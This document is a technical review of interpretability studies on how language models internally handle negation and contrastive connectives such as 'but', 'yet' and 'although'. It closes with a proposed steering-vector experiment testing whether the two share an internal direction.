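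No single head accounts for much of the change in preference. Restoring what the head in layer 31 takes from words like "Spain" undid less than 1% of that change. Restoring five heads and 256 neurons together undid 35%, compared with 2% for random sets of the same size.

The neurons tend to promote the same few answers regardless of which one the question excludes. If a model usually answers negated questions about capitals with "Paris", that answer is right for Spain but wrong for France. In almost every combination of model and benchmark, the models changed their answers less often when the original answer was also the usual answer to negated questions.

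This differs from construction because a favourite answer doesn't depend on what the prompt excludes, as a representation of "not a gas" would. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to "not", the original answer became much less likely, and the alternative also became less likely, but by a smaller amount. The neurons therefore seem to work more by suppression in these questions. This may be because "not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities, such as solids and liquids, while "not the capital of Spain" doesn't narrow the answer to anything in particular.

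### Two explanations for the failures

Zhou and colleagues attribute wrong answers to a separate shortcut that competes with the negation, while Yoon and colleagues think the negation itself is too weak. When Gemma 3-12B wrongly repeated its original answer, the layer 31 head's attention to "Spain" still fell, but only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons stopped the repetition in about 40% of cases.

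They also tried training the model to respond more strongly. If a is the list of logits after the ordinary question and b the list after the negated one, the training target was

a + β(b − a), with β at least 1

The difference b − a is the shift caused by "not", and β makes it larger. After training on one set of factual questions, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer on 97% of negated questions of that type, up from 58%. On five other benchmarks, the figure rose from 47% to 85%. The model's own shift evidently pointed in a useful direction but was too small, as high sensitivity with low accuracy would suggest.

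The two explanations may partly describe the same heads. If a late head attends to "amphibian" and promotes "frog", one account calls it a shortcut head, while the other describes it as a head whose attention to "amphibian" has not dropped enough. But the heads can't be the whole explanation in Gemma. Removing what five of them read from words like "Spain" stopped only 5% of the repetitions, and these heads did not support the original answer more strongly in the failures than in the successes.

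### GPT-2 Small and sparse autoencoder features

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences to look for the heads that handle negation in a much smaller model. They scored each pair by the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one. Changing the attention outputs in layers 4 to 6 affected this score most, and one head in each of layers 4 and 5 stood out. Disabling random heads had little effect.

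The location of the heads is plausible, but what they do is unclear. The paper counts a positive score as a failure to respond to negation, which is correct only if the target word suits the negated sentence. Suppose the target is "France" after "Paris is the capital of". A positive score then means that adding "not" made "France" less likely, as it should. On that reading, the reported 100% failure rate for sentences about capitals would mean that the model responded correctly to negation every time.

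The follow-up tests are inconclusive. Disabling the heads raised the score. In a test they call a rescue, Al Mofael and colleagues then gave the heads their values from the affirmative sentence, but the score rose further instead of returning to normal. On a separate set of more natural sentences, disabling the heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755, a change too small to mean much.

*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues) reports that GPT-2 Small did little better than chance on tests of logical negation and relied on which words were present rather than on how they combined. This is consistent with the other GPT-2 study, since attention heads could respond to the word "not" without applying it to anything. The result does make GPT-2 Small a poor choice for comparing "but" and "not".

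Tariq and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B with invented words, so that the model could not rely on facts it already knew. A small set of sparse autoencoder features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and changing these features reversed the model's logical judgment. Since the features respond to "fail" as well as "no", they can't be detectors of one particular word. They may represent something broader than grammatical negation, perhaps including unmet expectations, in which case "but" might activate them too. Tariq and colleagues did not report testing "but".

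### The stage at which negation acts

Layer numbers are not comparable between models of different sizes, so the table also gives each layer as a share of the model's depth.

| Study | Model | What happens | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | "not" is readable at the negated phrase | by 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3-12B | "not" affects the words for the kind of answer | 8–11 of 48 | 17–23% |
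| Tariq and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B | features respond to many kinds of negation | 10 of 46 | 22% |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | heads affect the score at the last token | 4–6 of 12 | 33–50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | attention brings the negation to the last token | around 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3-12B | the negation reaches the last token | 22–25 of 48 | 46–52% |

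The studies mostly agree that negation combines with nearby words in the first quarter of the model and influences the last token by about the middle, before the answer has fully formed. They disagree about which words it combines with, perhaps because their prompts have different sentence structures. "An amphibian" and "the capital of" both come right after "not" in their respective prompts.

The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ, but all the prompts are short and most concern facts. In the cafe and waiters prompts, "not" appears in the first clause and the completion is a judgment about something else, so the negation may reach the last token later or by another route.

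### What this predicts for "but"

None of these studies tested "but" or any other contrastive connective, so the following predictions are inference.

The first step can't work the same way for "but", because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "The waiters are not friendly", attention can copy "not" onto "friendly". In "The waiters are friendly, but the food is", "friendly" comes before the connective, so its activations are the same whether "but" or "and" follows. An experimenter who compares activations at "friendly" will therefore find an effect of "not" and none of "but", even if the model uses shared structure for the two words at later tokens. The same attention heads could still serve both words if they copy such markers onto the words that follow, "not" onto "friendly" and "but" onto "the food is".

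"Although" is different because it comes first, so in "Although the waiters are friendly, the food is", attention could mark "friendly" with "although" just as it does with "not". The earlier reasons for leaving "although" out of an average still apply, but the word would be a useful separate test of this step.

Construction depends most on having one phrase to negate. In "not a gas", that phrase is "a gas", which the model can replace with "a solid". "But" leaves the first clause unchanged, since the waiters are still friendly, and reverses the expectation that the food is good, which the model has to infer first. With "not friendly, and", the model instead reverses "friendly" first and then infers something about the food.

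One component could perform both reversals only if the model has already formed the expectation when the component acts. If the component were around layer 14 of Llama-3.1, the model would need to have inferred by then that the food is probably good. The component would also have to work on favourable and unfavourable judgments in general, so one that turns "gas" into "solid" would not help with "but".

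Suppression is the easier part for negation and contrast to share. Attention heads that attend less to "Spain" after "not" might also attend less to "friendly" after "but", which would make "good" less likely. But ignoring the description of the waiters would only remove a reason to predict that the food is good. Some other mechanism would have to make "bad" more likely than "good", and it could differ between "not" and "but".

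"But" and "not" could also look alike if the model tends to promote "bad" after either word, because each would then seem to reverse the judgment. The prompt with both words, "The waiters are not friendly, but the food is", would expose this tendency, since "bad" is the wrong answer there.

The late shortcut probably affects both "but" and "not" too, since "friendly" and "good" often occur together regardless of the connective. Disabling the shortcut heads might therefore strengthen the effects of both words, but that would show that the shortcut interferes with both words rather than that they share a representation.

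## What is known about how models handle "but"

Most early tests of contrastive connectives reversed the cafe prompts by giving the model both clauses and having it supply the connective. Success on these tests shows that the model can recognise a contrast, but not that "but" would change its completion.

### Choosing the connective

In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021), Pandia, Cong and Ettinger ran two tests of this kind on eight masked models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. In the first test, the models had to rank the original connective above 65 others in 17,476 passages of real text. They succeeded 42% to 66% of the time overall, but only 18% to 51% for concession, the denial of an expectation.

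Real text contains many clues besides meaning, so the second test used 30 pairs of nearly identical stories. In one pair, Mr. Brown needs glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. In one version he goes to the optician, which fits "so" or "therefore". In the other he goes to the shoe store, which fits a word like "however". A model passed only if it chose the right kind of connective in both versions, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance.

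Seven of the eight models passed at most 10% of the pairs. They did worse than chance because they tended to choose the same kind of connective in both versions. The smallest ALBERT model, for example, chose a concessive connective in 90% of the stories that needed one and 90% of those that didn't. The largest ALBERT model passed nine pairs (30%), when guessing would give seven or eight. These models are very small by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

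*Is Incoherence Surprising?* came closer to the cafe prompts because it measured the probability of the text after the connective. When "since" replaced a concessive "however", GPT-2 gave the rest of the passage a lower probability in 86% of cases. But part of this effect may have nothing to do with contrast. Replacing a concessive "although" with "though" lowered the probability of the rest in 84% of cases, while replacing "though" with "although" lowered it in only 43%. The two words mean much the same, so GPT-2 was probably responding to differences in their grammar or frequency.

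### Invented entities

A model may also choose the right connective because of facts it has stored. To see that "because" fits between "I prefer Dubai to New York" and "I hate snowy winters", a reader must know about the weather in both cities. Brubaker and colleagues kept such knowledge from helping by supplying the connective and testing whether a model could infer the fact. Their dataset, WUGNECTIVES, includes statements such as "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks." Feps and geks are made up, so the sentence is a model's only evidence that feps are leafy vegetables.

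The answer depends on two words:

| Speaker's attitude | "Because I ... leafy vegetables, I prefer feps" | "Although I ... leafy vegetables, I prefer feps" |
|---|---|---|
| love | feps are leafy vegetables | feps are not leafy vegetables |
| hate | feps are not leafy vegetables | feps are leafy vegetables |

This is the same sign rule as in the cafe prompts, with "hate" replacing "not" and "although" replacing "but".

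Other statements give an example ("I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" implies that daxes are wugs) or the order of invented events, such as Wugfest and Daxday. The dataset has 740 statements with 41 connectives in seven senses. Each statement is paired with 12 wordings of the question, which makes 8,880 prompts. Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One of them had extra training on step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek R1.

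| Kind of connective | Examples | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concession, two senses | "but", "however", "although" | all 17 models at about chance |
| Cause, two senses | "because", "so" | 13 models at least 5 points above chance in both senses, but only the reasoning model above 75% in both |
| Example, one sense | "for example", "such as" | most models at chance, the reasoning model at 82% |
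| Order in time, two senses | "before", "after" | generally above chance, but very uneven |

Some of the models' success at judging the order of events may come from a simple shortcut. Always choosing the event mentioned first gives the right answer for 92.5% of the prompts in one of the two senses.

Neither larger models nor models trained to follow instructions did reliably better on concession. Reasoning training improved accuracy on every kind of connective except concessive ones. A connective's frequency in a large collection of text did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so rarity doesn't explain the failure either.

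A model can score at chance without ignoring the connective. A model that relied only on "love" or "hate" would be right after "because" and wrong after "although". The reasoning model was right more than 75% of the time with causal connectives, so it should have scored below 25% with concessive ones if it had ignored the connective. It scored about 50%. The concessive connectives seem to have cancelled the usual inference without reversing it. Zhou and colleagues found that "not" often had a similarly incomplete effect. The average may hide differences between connectives, though. Models were often below chance when "although" or "even though" began the sentence, which would be expected if "hate" outweighed the connective.

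Brubaker and colleagues then repeated the test with real things, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Accuracy rose, especially in the larger models, but it rose least for concession. The improvement probably came from stored facts, since a model can use the fact that mangoes are fruits to answer correctly without using the connective. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that these models had not learned a general rule for "but" and "although" that they could apply to unfamiliar things.

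The evidence has limits. The researchers decided the right answers by linguistic argument, and some concessive sentences have other readings. They point out that someone can say "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" when Austin has tall buildings, just fewer than New York. They tried to avoid such cases by using properties that a thing either has or lacks, but one of them, having mountains nearby, is a matter of degree. They also took "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place" to show that Daxday came first, which is doubtful. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

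The task is also harder than the cafe prompts, where the model already has a prediction about the food and only has to reverse it after "but". With feps, the model has to infer from the speaker's preference a fact that would make "although" appropriate.

### Circuits for discourse relations

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for the connections inside a model that make it respond to a connective. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. They gave GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, two possible endings to choose from, such as "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". The model should choose the first after "Bob is hungry, so" and the second after "Bob is hungry, but".

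They measured the importance of each connection by activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt with "so" and save its activations.
2. Run it on the prompt with "but".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace what one connection carries with the saved value from the first run.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves back towards "he goes to the canteen".

In one illustration, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "the" is 0.9 after "so" and −0.8 after "but". Restoring one connection raises the figure for "but" to −0.7, so the connection accounts for a small part of the effect.

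Testing every connection this way would take too long, so Miao and Kan used an approximation called attribution patching. If a is what a connection carries after "so" and a′ is what it carries after "but", the estimated effect of restoring it is

(a − a′) · ∇L

where L is the score for the first ending over the second, and the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes with the values arriving at the far end of the connection. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for all connections at once. The method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is only roughly true for large changes.

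For each of 13 relations, the researchers ranked the model's connections by average effect size. Restoring the top 200 or so, about 0.2% of the total, recovered around 90% of the full model's preference for the original ending. Restoring the same number of random connections recovered almost nothing. With a circuit from another task, in which the model has to work out who received a drink, recovery levelled off at about 50%.

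The circuits do control the choice of ending, but the model was a GPT-2 that had been given extra training. Before that, it could hardly follow the instructions. Miao and Kan first trained it to choose between endings in this format, and it still scored only 46% with the original connectives and 58% with the replacements. Training on examples of the task itself raised both figures to 80%. Some of the circuits may therefore come from that training rather than from learning to predict text.

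### Overlap between contrast and other relations

Miao and Kan treated concession and contrast as separate relations, with "however" as the standard connective for concession and "by comparison" for contrast. They merged the 1,000 most important connections for each relation into a single circuit of 568 connections. These must be the connections the two lists share, since combining the lists in full would leave at least 1,000.

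| Relations | Standard connectives | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| concession and contrast | "however", "by comparison" | 568 |
| reason and result | "because", "so" | 564 |
| earlier and later events | "then", "previously" | 575 |
| summary and detail | "in short", "specifically" | 565 |
| all 13 relations | | 137 |

Concession and contrast share more than half of their main connections, but so do the other related pairs. The overlap therefore doesn't suggest that concession and contrast are unusually closely linked.

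Any two relations, even unrelated ones, share about 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, with somewhat more overlap between similar relations. If the model has roughly 100,000 connections, as the 0.2% figure implies, two random sets of 200 would typically share none or one.

Much of this overlap may come from the experiment's design. Every prompt asks the model to choose between two listed endings, so every circuit probably includes connections for reading the options and producing the first word of one of them. The circuits for "however" and "so" also each come partly from comparing the two words, so a connection that distinguishes the words can rank highly in both circuits, even if it carries opposite information in each.

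Overlap also did not predict whether one relation's circuit would work for another. The correlation was −0.007, though the narrow range of overlaps would make any relationship hard to detect. Finding that the circuits for "but" and "not" shared half their connections would therefore not show that they shared a function.

### Negation and antonyms in the circuits

Miao and Kan also found circuits for five linguistic features and compared them with the circuits for relations. The circuit for modality (words like "could" and "should") overlapped most with those for relations, and the circuit for coreference (words like "she" for somebody already mentioned) overlapped least. Negation overlapped substantially with most relations in three of the four collections of text. Antonyms overlapped less with causal and temporal relations than with others, which fits their use in plain opposition ("she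 is tall but he is short").

This is very weak evidence that "but" and "not" share internal structure, because some of the prompts already contain words that signal contrast. One negation prompt is "He expected an easy task, but it was", which the model should complete with "not", and another contains "though". Any overlap with the circuit for concession could come from these connectives. The antonym prompts have a similar problem, since their examples include "unlike" and "far from".

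The negation prompts also differ from those in the studies that traced the effect of a "not" in the prompt, because the model has to produce "not", or a word like "delayed", after reading a sentence that raises an expectation.

GPT-4o mini wrote the endings for the replacement connectives, and its instructions for contrastive ones were to "try to use negation or contrastive signal". For example, one passage about a pay raise continues, after "but", with "most other employees were not granted any wage increase". During its extra training, GPT-2 could therefore have learned to choose the option containing "not" after a contrastive connective, which would create overlap between contrast and negation without any shared mechanism for reversal. Negation also overlapped with most relations, so the overlap is not specific to contrast.

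### "Yet" and "not" in the same sentences

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, came closest to studying both words together. They asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to fill a blank with "able" or "unable".

| First clause | "so she was ___ to join the team" | "yet she was ___ to join the team" |
|---|---|---|
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

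When the first clause describes something good, such as studying hard, all the answers are reversed. As in the cafe prompts, the sentence with both words tests whether a model can handle two reversals.

With no worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines two measures of accuracy, and Mistral scored 0.80. Since a model of about the same size performed at chance on concession in WUGNECTIVES, the difference probably lies in the tasks. LLaMA has learned that people who break rules tend to be left out of teams, so "yet" has an expectation to reverse. The prompt also included an instruction to consider whether the sentence implied causation or contrast.

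The researchers then patched activations between sentences with "so" and sentences with "yet". Patching at the connective changed the answer in the early and middle layers but not in later ones. This is expected, because replacing the activation of "yet" in the first layers is almost the same as changing the word, while by the later layers the model has already moved the relevant information to other tokens. Patching at the last token of the prompt flipped the answer around layer 15 of 32.

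They reported similar patterns when they added "not" to the first clause instead. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that attention brings negation to the last token around layer 14 of Llama-3.1, which also has 32 layers. The effects of "yet" and "not" therefore seem to reach the end of the prompt at about the same stage.

This result suggests a shared representation but doesn't establish one. Patching the whole activation at the last token transfers everything in it, including any preference for "able" or "unable" already computed. Two separate computations would therefore give the same result if both finished by layer 15. Bhattacharyya and Wein also found that the attention outputs of some layers favoured one answer whatever the sentence. For example, layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable", and this bias could make "yet" and "not" look alike.

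Their probes provide some support for a precondition of sharing, which is that information about the first clause is available early enough for a shared component to use. A component that reverses an expectation after "yet" needs this information, including any "not" in the clause. At the connective, the probes could detect whether the first clause was favourable, after taking negation into account, most accurately from heads within about five layers of layer 10.

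The study also shows how much measured overlap depends on the prompt. Bhattacharyya and Wein ranked connections by attribution patching and compared the top 1,000 from different versions of the task. Prompts with and without worked examples had only 51% of these connections in common, and only 33.9% for negative verbs like "breaks rules". Between positive and negative verbs, the overlap was 60.8% without examples and 79.4% with them. Bhattacharyya and Wein did not compare the connections that respond to "yet" with those that respond to "not", which would test most directly whether contrast and negation share structure.

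### Why the two literatures do not yet meet

Researchers have studied how models process connectives internally less than how they process negation, and some of the work is only correlational. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the attention scores of 23 models to identify relations between passages in 13 languages. In the model they examined most closely, Aya-23-35B, a category combining contrast and concession was among the easiest to detect, most clearly around layers 10 to 20. But many of the passages contain a connective, so the probes may partly have detected words like "but" rather than the contrast they mark. Similarly, sparse autoencoder features that are automatically labelled as representing contrast may partly respond to these words.

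The causal studies of connectives also use a different baseline from the one the cafe prompts need. Bhattacharyya and Wein compared "yet" with "so", but changing "so" to "yet" removes a causal link as well as adding a contrast. Miao and Kan compared "however" mainly with words like "because" and "for example". They compared it with "and" only as one of five comparisons that they averaged to find the circuit for "and".

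Finally, components from the two literatures can't be matched by position alone. Miao and Kan found that connections specific to discourse relations ran mostly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20 of GPT-2 medium. These layers are roughly in the middle of the model, where negation also acts in larger models. But a discourse relation links whole clauses, while most of the negation studies used short statements, and Miao and Kan's model was also given two possible endings. A connection in their specially trained GPT-2 also has no obvious counterpart among the attention heads of Llama or Gemma.

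## Testing whether contrast and negation use the same internal direction

To test whether "but" and "not" share a direction, an experimenter has to compute both directions in the same model. Nguyen and colleagues have already used a suitable method to test whether models handle English "not", French "ne ... pas" and their Vietnamese and Chinese counterparts in the same way.

### One direction for negation in four languages

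They studied six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters as the models translated short sentences. For each language, they built 350 pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They used 150 to compute the direction, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. No negated word appeared in more than one of these groups.

The direction d is the average difference in activation at one layer. In the main experiments, they measured it at the first token of the word that "not" applies to ("finish"):

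d = (1/150) Σ [h(with "not") − h(without "not")]

They then added a multiple of d to the activation of every token in a new sentence while the model read it:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α should make the model translate an affirmative sentence as a negative one, and a negative α should make it drop a negation. A translation counted as a flip only if it had the intended polarity, was in the right language, wasn't garbled and kept the rest of the content. For each model, the layer that worked best in English (layer 10 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example) was used for all four languages.

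| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between directions from two languages | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| Negation added with another language's direction | 80.0% to 95.1% of sentences on average, depending on the model |
| Negation removed with another language's direction | 79.7% to 94.7% on average |
| Negation added with a random direction of the same length | 0% |
| Negation removed with a random direction of the same length | 0% to 8% |

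A random change can make a model drop a "not" but hardly ever makes it insert one, so the results for adding negation are more convincing than those for removing it. Some pairs also had weak results that the averages don't show. In Llama, for example, the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences.

Subtracting the direction can also reverse negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word like "unwilling" or "unclear", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them. In another case, subtracting it changed "Colleagues rarely order takeout" to "Colleagues often order takeout".

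Nguyen and colleagues also found single sparse autoencoder features that worked nearly as well. They ranked features by how much more active they were in negated sentences, then tested the top ten from each of a few layers. Only a small fraction had a strong effect, but the best feature flipped at least 91% of sentences in every language in Gemma 3 4B and at least 93% in Qwen3.5 9B. Llama's best feature flipped 57% to 92%, depending on the language. The Gemma feature is active mainly on the negation word, the Llama feature on other words in negated sentences, and the Qwen feature on both. The English directions and features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian.

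This is strong evidence that the languages share something the models can use, but weaker evidence about how much the models rely on it in ordinary runs. The best α was usually 2 or 4, which means adding several times the difference that "not" normally makes to every word. Translation is also easier than the waiters prompts in one respect, because the model only has to pass the negation on rather than draw a conclusion from it.

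### How one large number can distort a cosine

For the three Gemma models, the cosines in the table leave out one coordinate of each direction. In Gemma 3 4B, this coordinate was about 2,000 times as large as the median coordinate and accounted for 86% to 93% of each direction's squared length.

Suppose one number makes up a share a of the squared length of one direction and a share b of the other's, with the same sign in both. If r is the cosine between the remaining numbers, the overall cosine is

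√(ab) + √[(1 − a)(1 − b)] × r

When a and b are both 0.9, the cosine is 0.9 + 0.1r, so two directions with nothing else in common would still have a cosine of 0.9. Setting the large number to zero lowered the average cosine between languages from 0.96 to 0.64 in Gemma 3 4B.

The large number can also lower the average cosine. In Gemma 3 1B, its share ranged from 0.2% in one language to 53% in another. The first term of the formula is small when a and b are this unequal, and removing the number raised the average cosine from 0.54 to 0.64. No single number dominated in the Qwen and Llama models.

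Removing these large numbers before steering changed the negation flip rates by less than one percentage point on average. The directions for "but" and "not" in Gemma could therefore have a cosine of 0.96 for reasons unrelated to either word, and "because" might score just as high. Before computing cosines, the experimenter should look for any number that is far larger than the rest across all the directions and set it to zero.

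### Features that recur without having an effect

Evidence from an earlier study is less clear about negation across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect concepts such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each concept and language, they identified the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced the probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages. Nguyen and colleagues describe the sharing for negation in that study as weak, but Brinkmann and colleagues mention negation only as one of a few concepts whose overlap differed between the two models.

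The two sets of results are compatible. Brinkmann and colleagues used one middle layer, added up the activations of all the words in a sentence, and chose features by their effect on a probe. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the layer and feature that best controlled the translation. Two languages could have different lists of 32 features and still share the one that best controls the translation.

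Brinkmann and colleagues also compared different concepts with each other, which is closer to comparing "but" with "not". On average, two concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%, probably because words like French "il" express both. "But" and "not" often occur together in corrections, so their features might overlap for a similar reason.

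A feature that is active in every condition tested may still have little or no effect on a model's output. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that make a model start translating. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 each had 22 features that were active in all four language combinations tested. The researchers then doubled each feature's activation and, separately, set it to zero. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translations when doubled and harmed them when removed. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects.

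These translation features were selected mainly for being active just before or after the text to translate, which is a loose criterion. A search for features that are active after both "but" and "not" would be just as loose, so each feature it found would need the same two tests.

### How well a cosine predicts an effect

Similar directions often have different effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effect on 67. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering towards one behaviour affected another. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while steering effects can be asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When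 both effects were statistically significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviours in four models and also found that cosine similarity was only a modest predictor.

Even for a single task, two directions can have a high cosine similarity without working on each other's prompts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared directions for the same task that came from differently worded prompts. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of directions had a cosine above 0.80, yet a direction from one wording gave the right answer less than 40% of the time with the other. A high cosine therefore doesn't guarantee success, but this result doesn't show that it predicts failure, because many of the failures came from tasks that were hard anyway.

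Directions with a low cosine can also have similar effects. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce both text and images. They computed a direction from sentences like "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", then added it while the model generated an image. In one model, Emu3.5, the text and image directions for nearly every concept had a cosine close to zero. The text directions still changed images at least as well as the image directions, though the image directions were rather weak. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* gives an example within text, where a vector from one set of questions worked on another set even though that set's own vector pointed in a different direction.

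A test of "but" and "not" therefore needs interventions as well as a cosine.

### Computing directions for "but" and "not"

No published study appears to have run this test, so it is described here as a proposal. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good first model because researchers have already traced negation in it, no single activation value dominates the others, and sparse autoencoders for its base version are publicly available. The experimenter should first confirm that the model handles both "and" and "but", each with and without "not", because a direction for an ability the model lacks would be meaningless.

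The two directions are

d(but) = average of [h("but") − h("and")]

d(not) = average of [h("not") − h(affirmative)]

The experiment could follow Nguyen and colleagues by using 150 sentence frames for each average, another 100 to choose settings, and 100 for the final test. The two words need separate frames for the reasons given above about shared baselines.

Half the frames should begin with something good and half with something bad. After "friendly", both "but" and "not" make "bad" more likely, so the two directions could be similar only because both point towards "bad". After "rude", both words make "good" more likely. Averaging over both halves should largely cancel these effects and leave the effect each word has in every frame.

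The main comparison must use the same layer for both words. The experimenter should choose that layer by how well each direction works on its own word's prompts, before comparing the words. If the best layers differ, a second comparison can use each word's best layer. Vectors from different layers can be compared because each layer adds its output to its input, which keeps them in the same space, though later layers may use a direction differently.

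One sensible way to match positions is to read both directions at the last token of the prompt ("is"). The other is to read each direction at the word it most directly affects ("friendly" for "not" and "food" for "but").

Tests at the words that "not" and "but" affect may be more likely to reveal a shared direction than tests at the last token. If the model marked "not" and "but" in the same way at the last token, it would have two marks there after "not friendly, but" and would need to treat them as equivalent to none. A model could learn this, but it would be simpler to put one mark on "friendly" and another on "food", then process them in turn. The same direction would then serve both "not" and "but" at different places in the sentence.

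### The null and the ceiling for the cosine

A mean direction is useful only if it resembles the differences it averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this resemblance as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean. Yoon and colleagues' figure of 0.85 for "not" in factual questions is high by this measure. A much lower figure for "but" would suggest that the word has different effects in different sentences, perhaps because it denies an expectation in some and marks a plain opposition in others.

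The cosine between d(but) and d(not) then needs a lower reference point, or null. Two random n-dimensional directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude, which is 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional activations. Almost any two real directions could exceed that, so a fairer null is the cosine between d(but) and the directions for comparison words such as "because" and "very".

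The ceiling is the cosine between two directions that ought to be the same. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that it depends heavily on which directions are compared. The cosines were about 0.99 when they kept the English sentences and changed only the language of the translation, but fell to between 0.48 and 0.82 when they changed the language of the sentences. Even then, the directions could still largely replace each other. For "but", the corresponding comparisons are between two halves of the frames and between "but" and "yet". A cosine of 0.5 between "but" and "not" would be low relative to the first ceiling and perhaps quite high relative to the second.

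### Adding each direction to the other word's prompts

The simplest version starts from "The waiters are friendly, and the food is". The experimenter adds d(not) to the activations of "the food is", measures the change in D, and repeats this with d(but). Both directions should have the same length. D should fall in the frames about friendly waiters and rise in those about rude waiters. A direction that only promotes "bad" would lower D in both.

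Zeng and colleagues divide the effect of a borrowed direction by the effect of the native one and call the result recovery. If the native d(but) lowers D by 3 and the borrowed d(not) lowers it by 2.4, recovery is 0.8. The ratio can mislead when the native direction has little effect. In Emu3.5, text directions had an average recovery of 1.10 on images, largely because the image directions had so little effect. Reports of recovery should therefore include both effects.

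An effect at strength α = 1 is the most informative, because the added vector is then as large as the average difference the word itself makes. If the effect appears only at α = 4, the model may be responding to an activation that it never produces in ordinary text.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) is the best precedent for comparing different constructions within one language. It studied seven constructions in which a word appears far from its usual place, such as "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". The researchers trained a direction on one construction and used it to change the model's predictions in the others. The direction had a much larger effect in those constructions than in two control tasks. One control had similar possible next words but no displaced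 word, so the weaker effect there shows that the direction wasn't just promoting certain words.

"But" and "not" also need to be tested on separate tasks, because in the waiters prompts they start from the same baseline and lead to the same answer. Nguyen and colleagues' translations can test negation. If adding d(but) to "He is happy with the price" produces a translation meaning "He is not happy with the price", the "but" direction can negate a sentence that has nothing to contrast. The two endings used by Miao and Kan can test contrast. If the "not" direction can also signal contrast, adding d(not) after "Bob is hungry, and" should make "the canteen is closed" more likely than "he goes to the canteen".

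The most demanding version of the test adds each direction to a prompt that already contains the other word. Adding d(not) to "The waiters are friendly, but the food is" should make "good" likely again if the direction reverses the expected judgement. If the direction instead pushes the model away from favourable words in general, "bad" will become even more likely.

If the model predicts "bad" after the experimenter adds d(not) to "the food is", it might be continuing as though the text read "the food is not", in which case the sentence would be praise. Letting the model finish the sentence would help, since "so we'll be back" would suggest this explanation and "so we won't be back" would suggest that "bad" is meant as criticism.

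### Removing each direction

Adding a direction to the model's activations shows what effects it can have. To test whether the model normally depends on that direction, the experimenter has to remove it and see what the model can no longer do.

Subtracting a large multiple of d, as in the translation experiments, goes too far, because it can push the model into the opposite state. A gentler method replaces only the part of the activation that lies along the direction with its value from the baseline prompt. If u is d(not) scaled to a length of 1, the new activation in the "but" prompt is

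h′ = h + [h("and") · u − h · u] u

Boguraev and colleagues used the same kind of swap with their trained directions. The experimenter should make the swap at every token after the connective and in every layer from the chosen one onwards, because the model could otherwise restore the missing information from another token.

The cosine between the directions for "but" and "not" gives a rough estimate of how much removing d(not) should weaken the effect of "but". If the cosine is 0.6, removing d(not) shortens the "but" difference by 0.6², or 36%, along its own direction. The effect of "but" should then fall by about 36% if later layers respond equally to every part of the difference. A fall of nearly 100% would mean that the effect depends on the part shared with "not", while a fall of nearly zero would mean that it depends on the rest.

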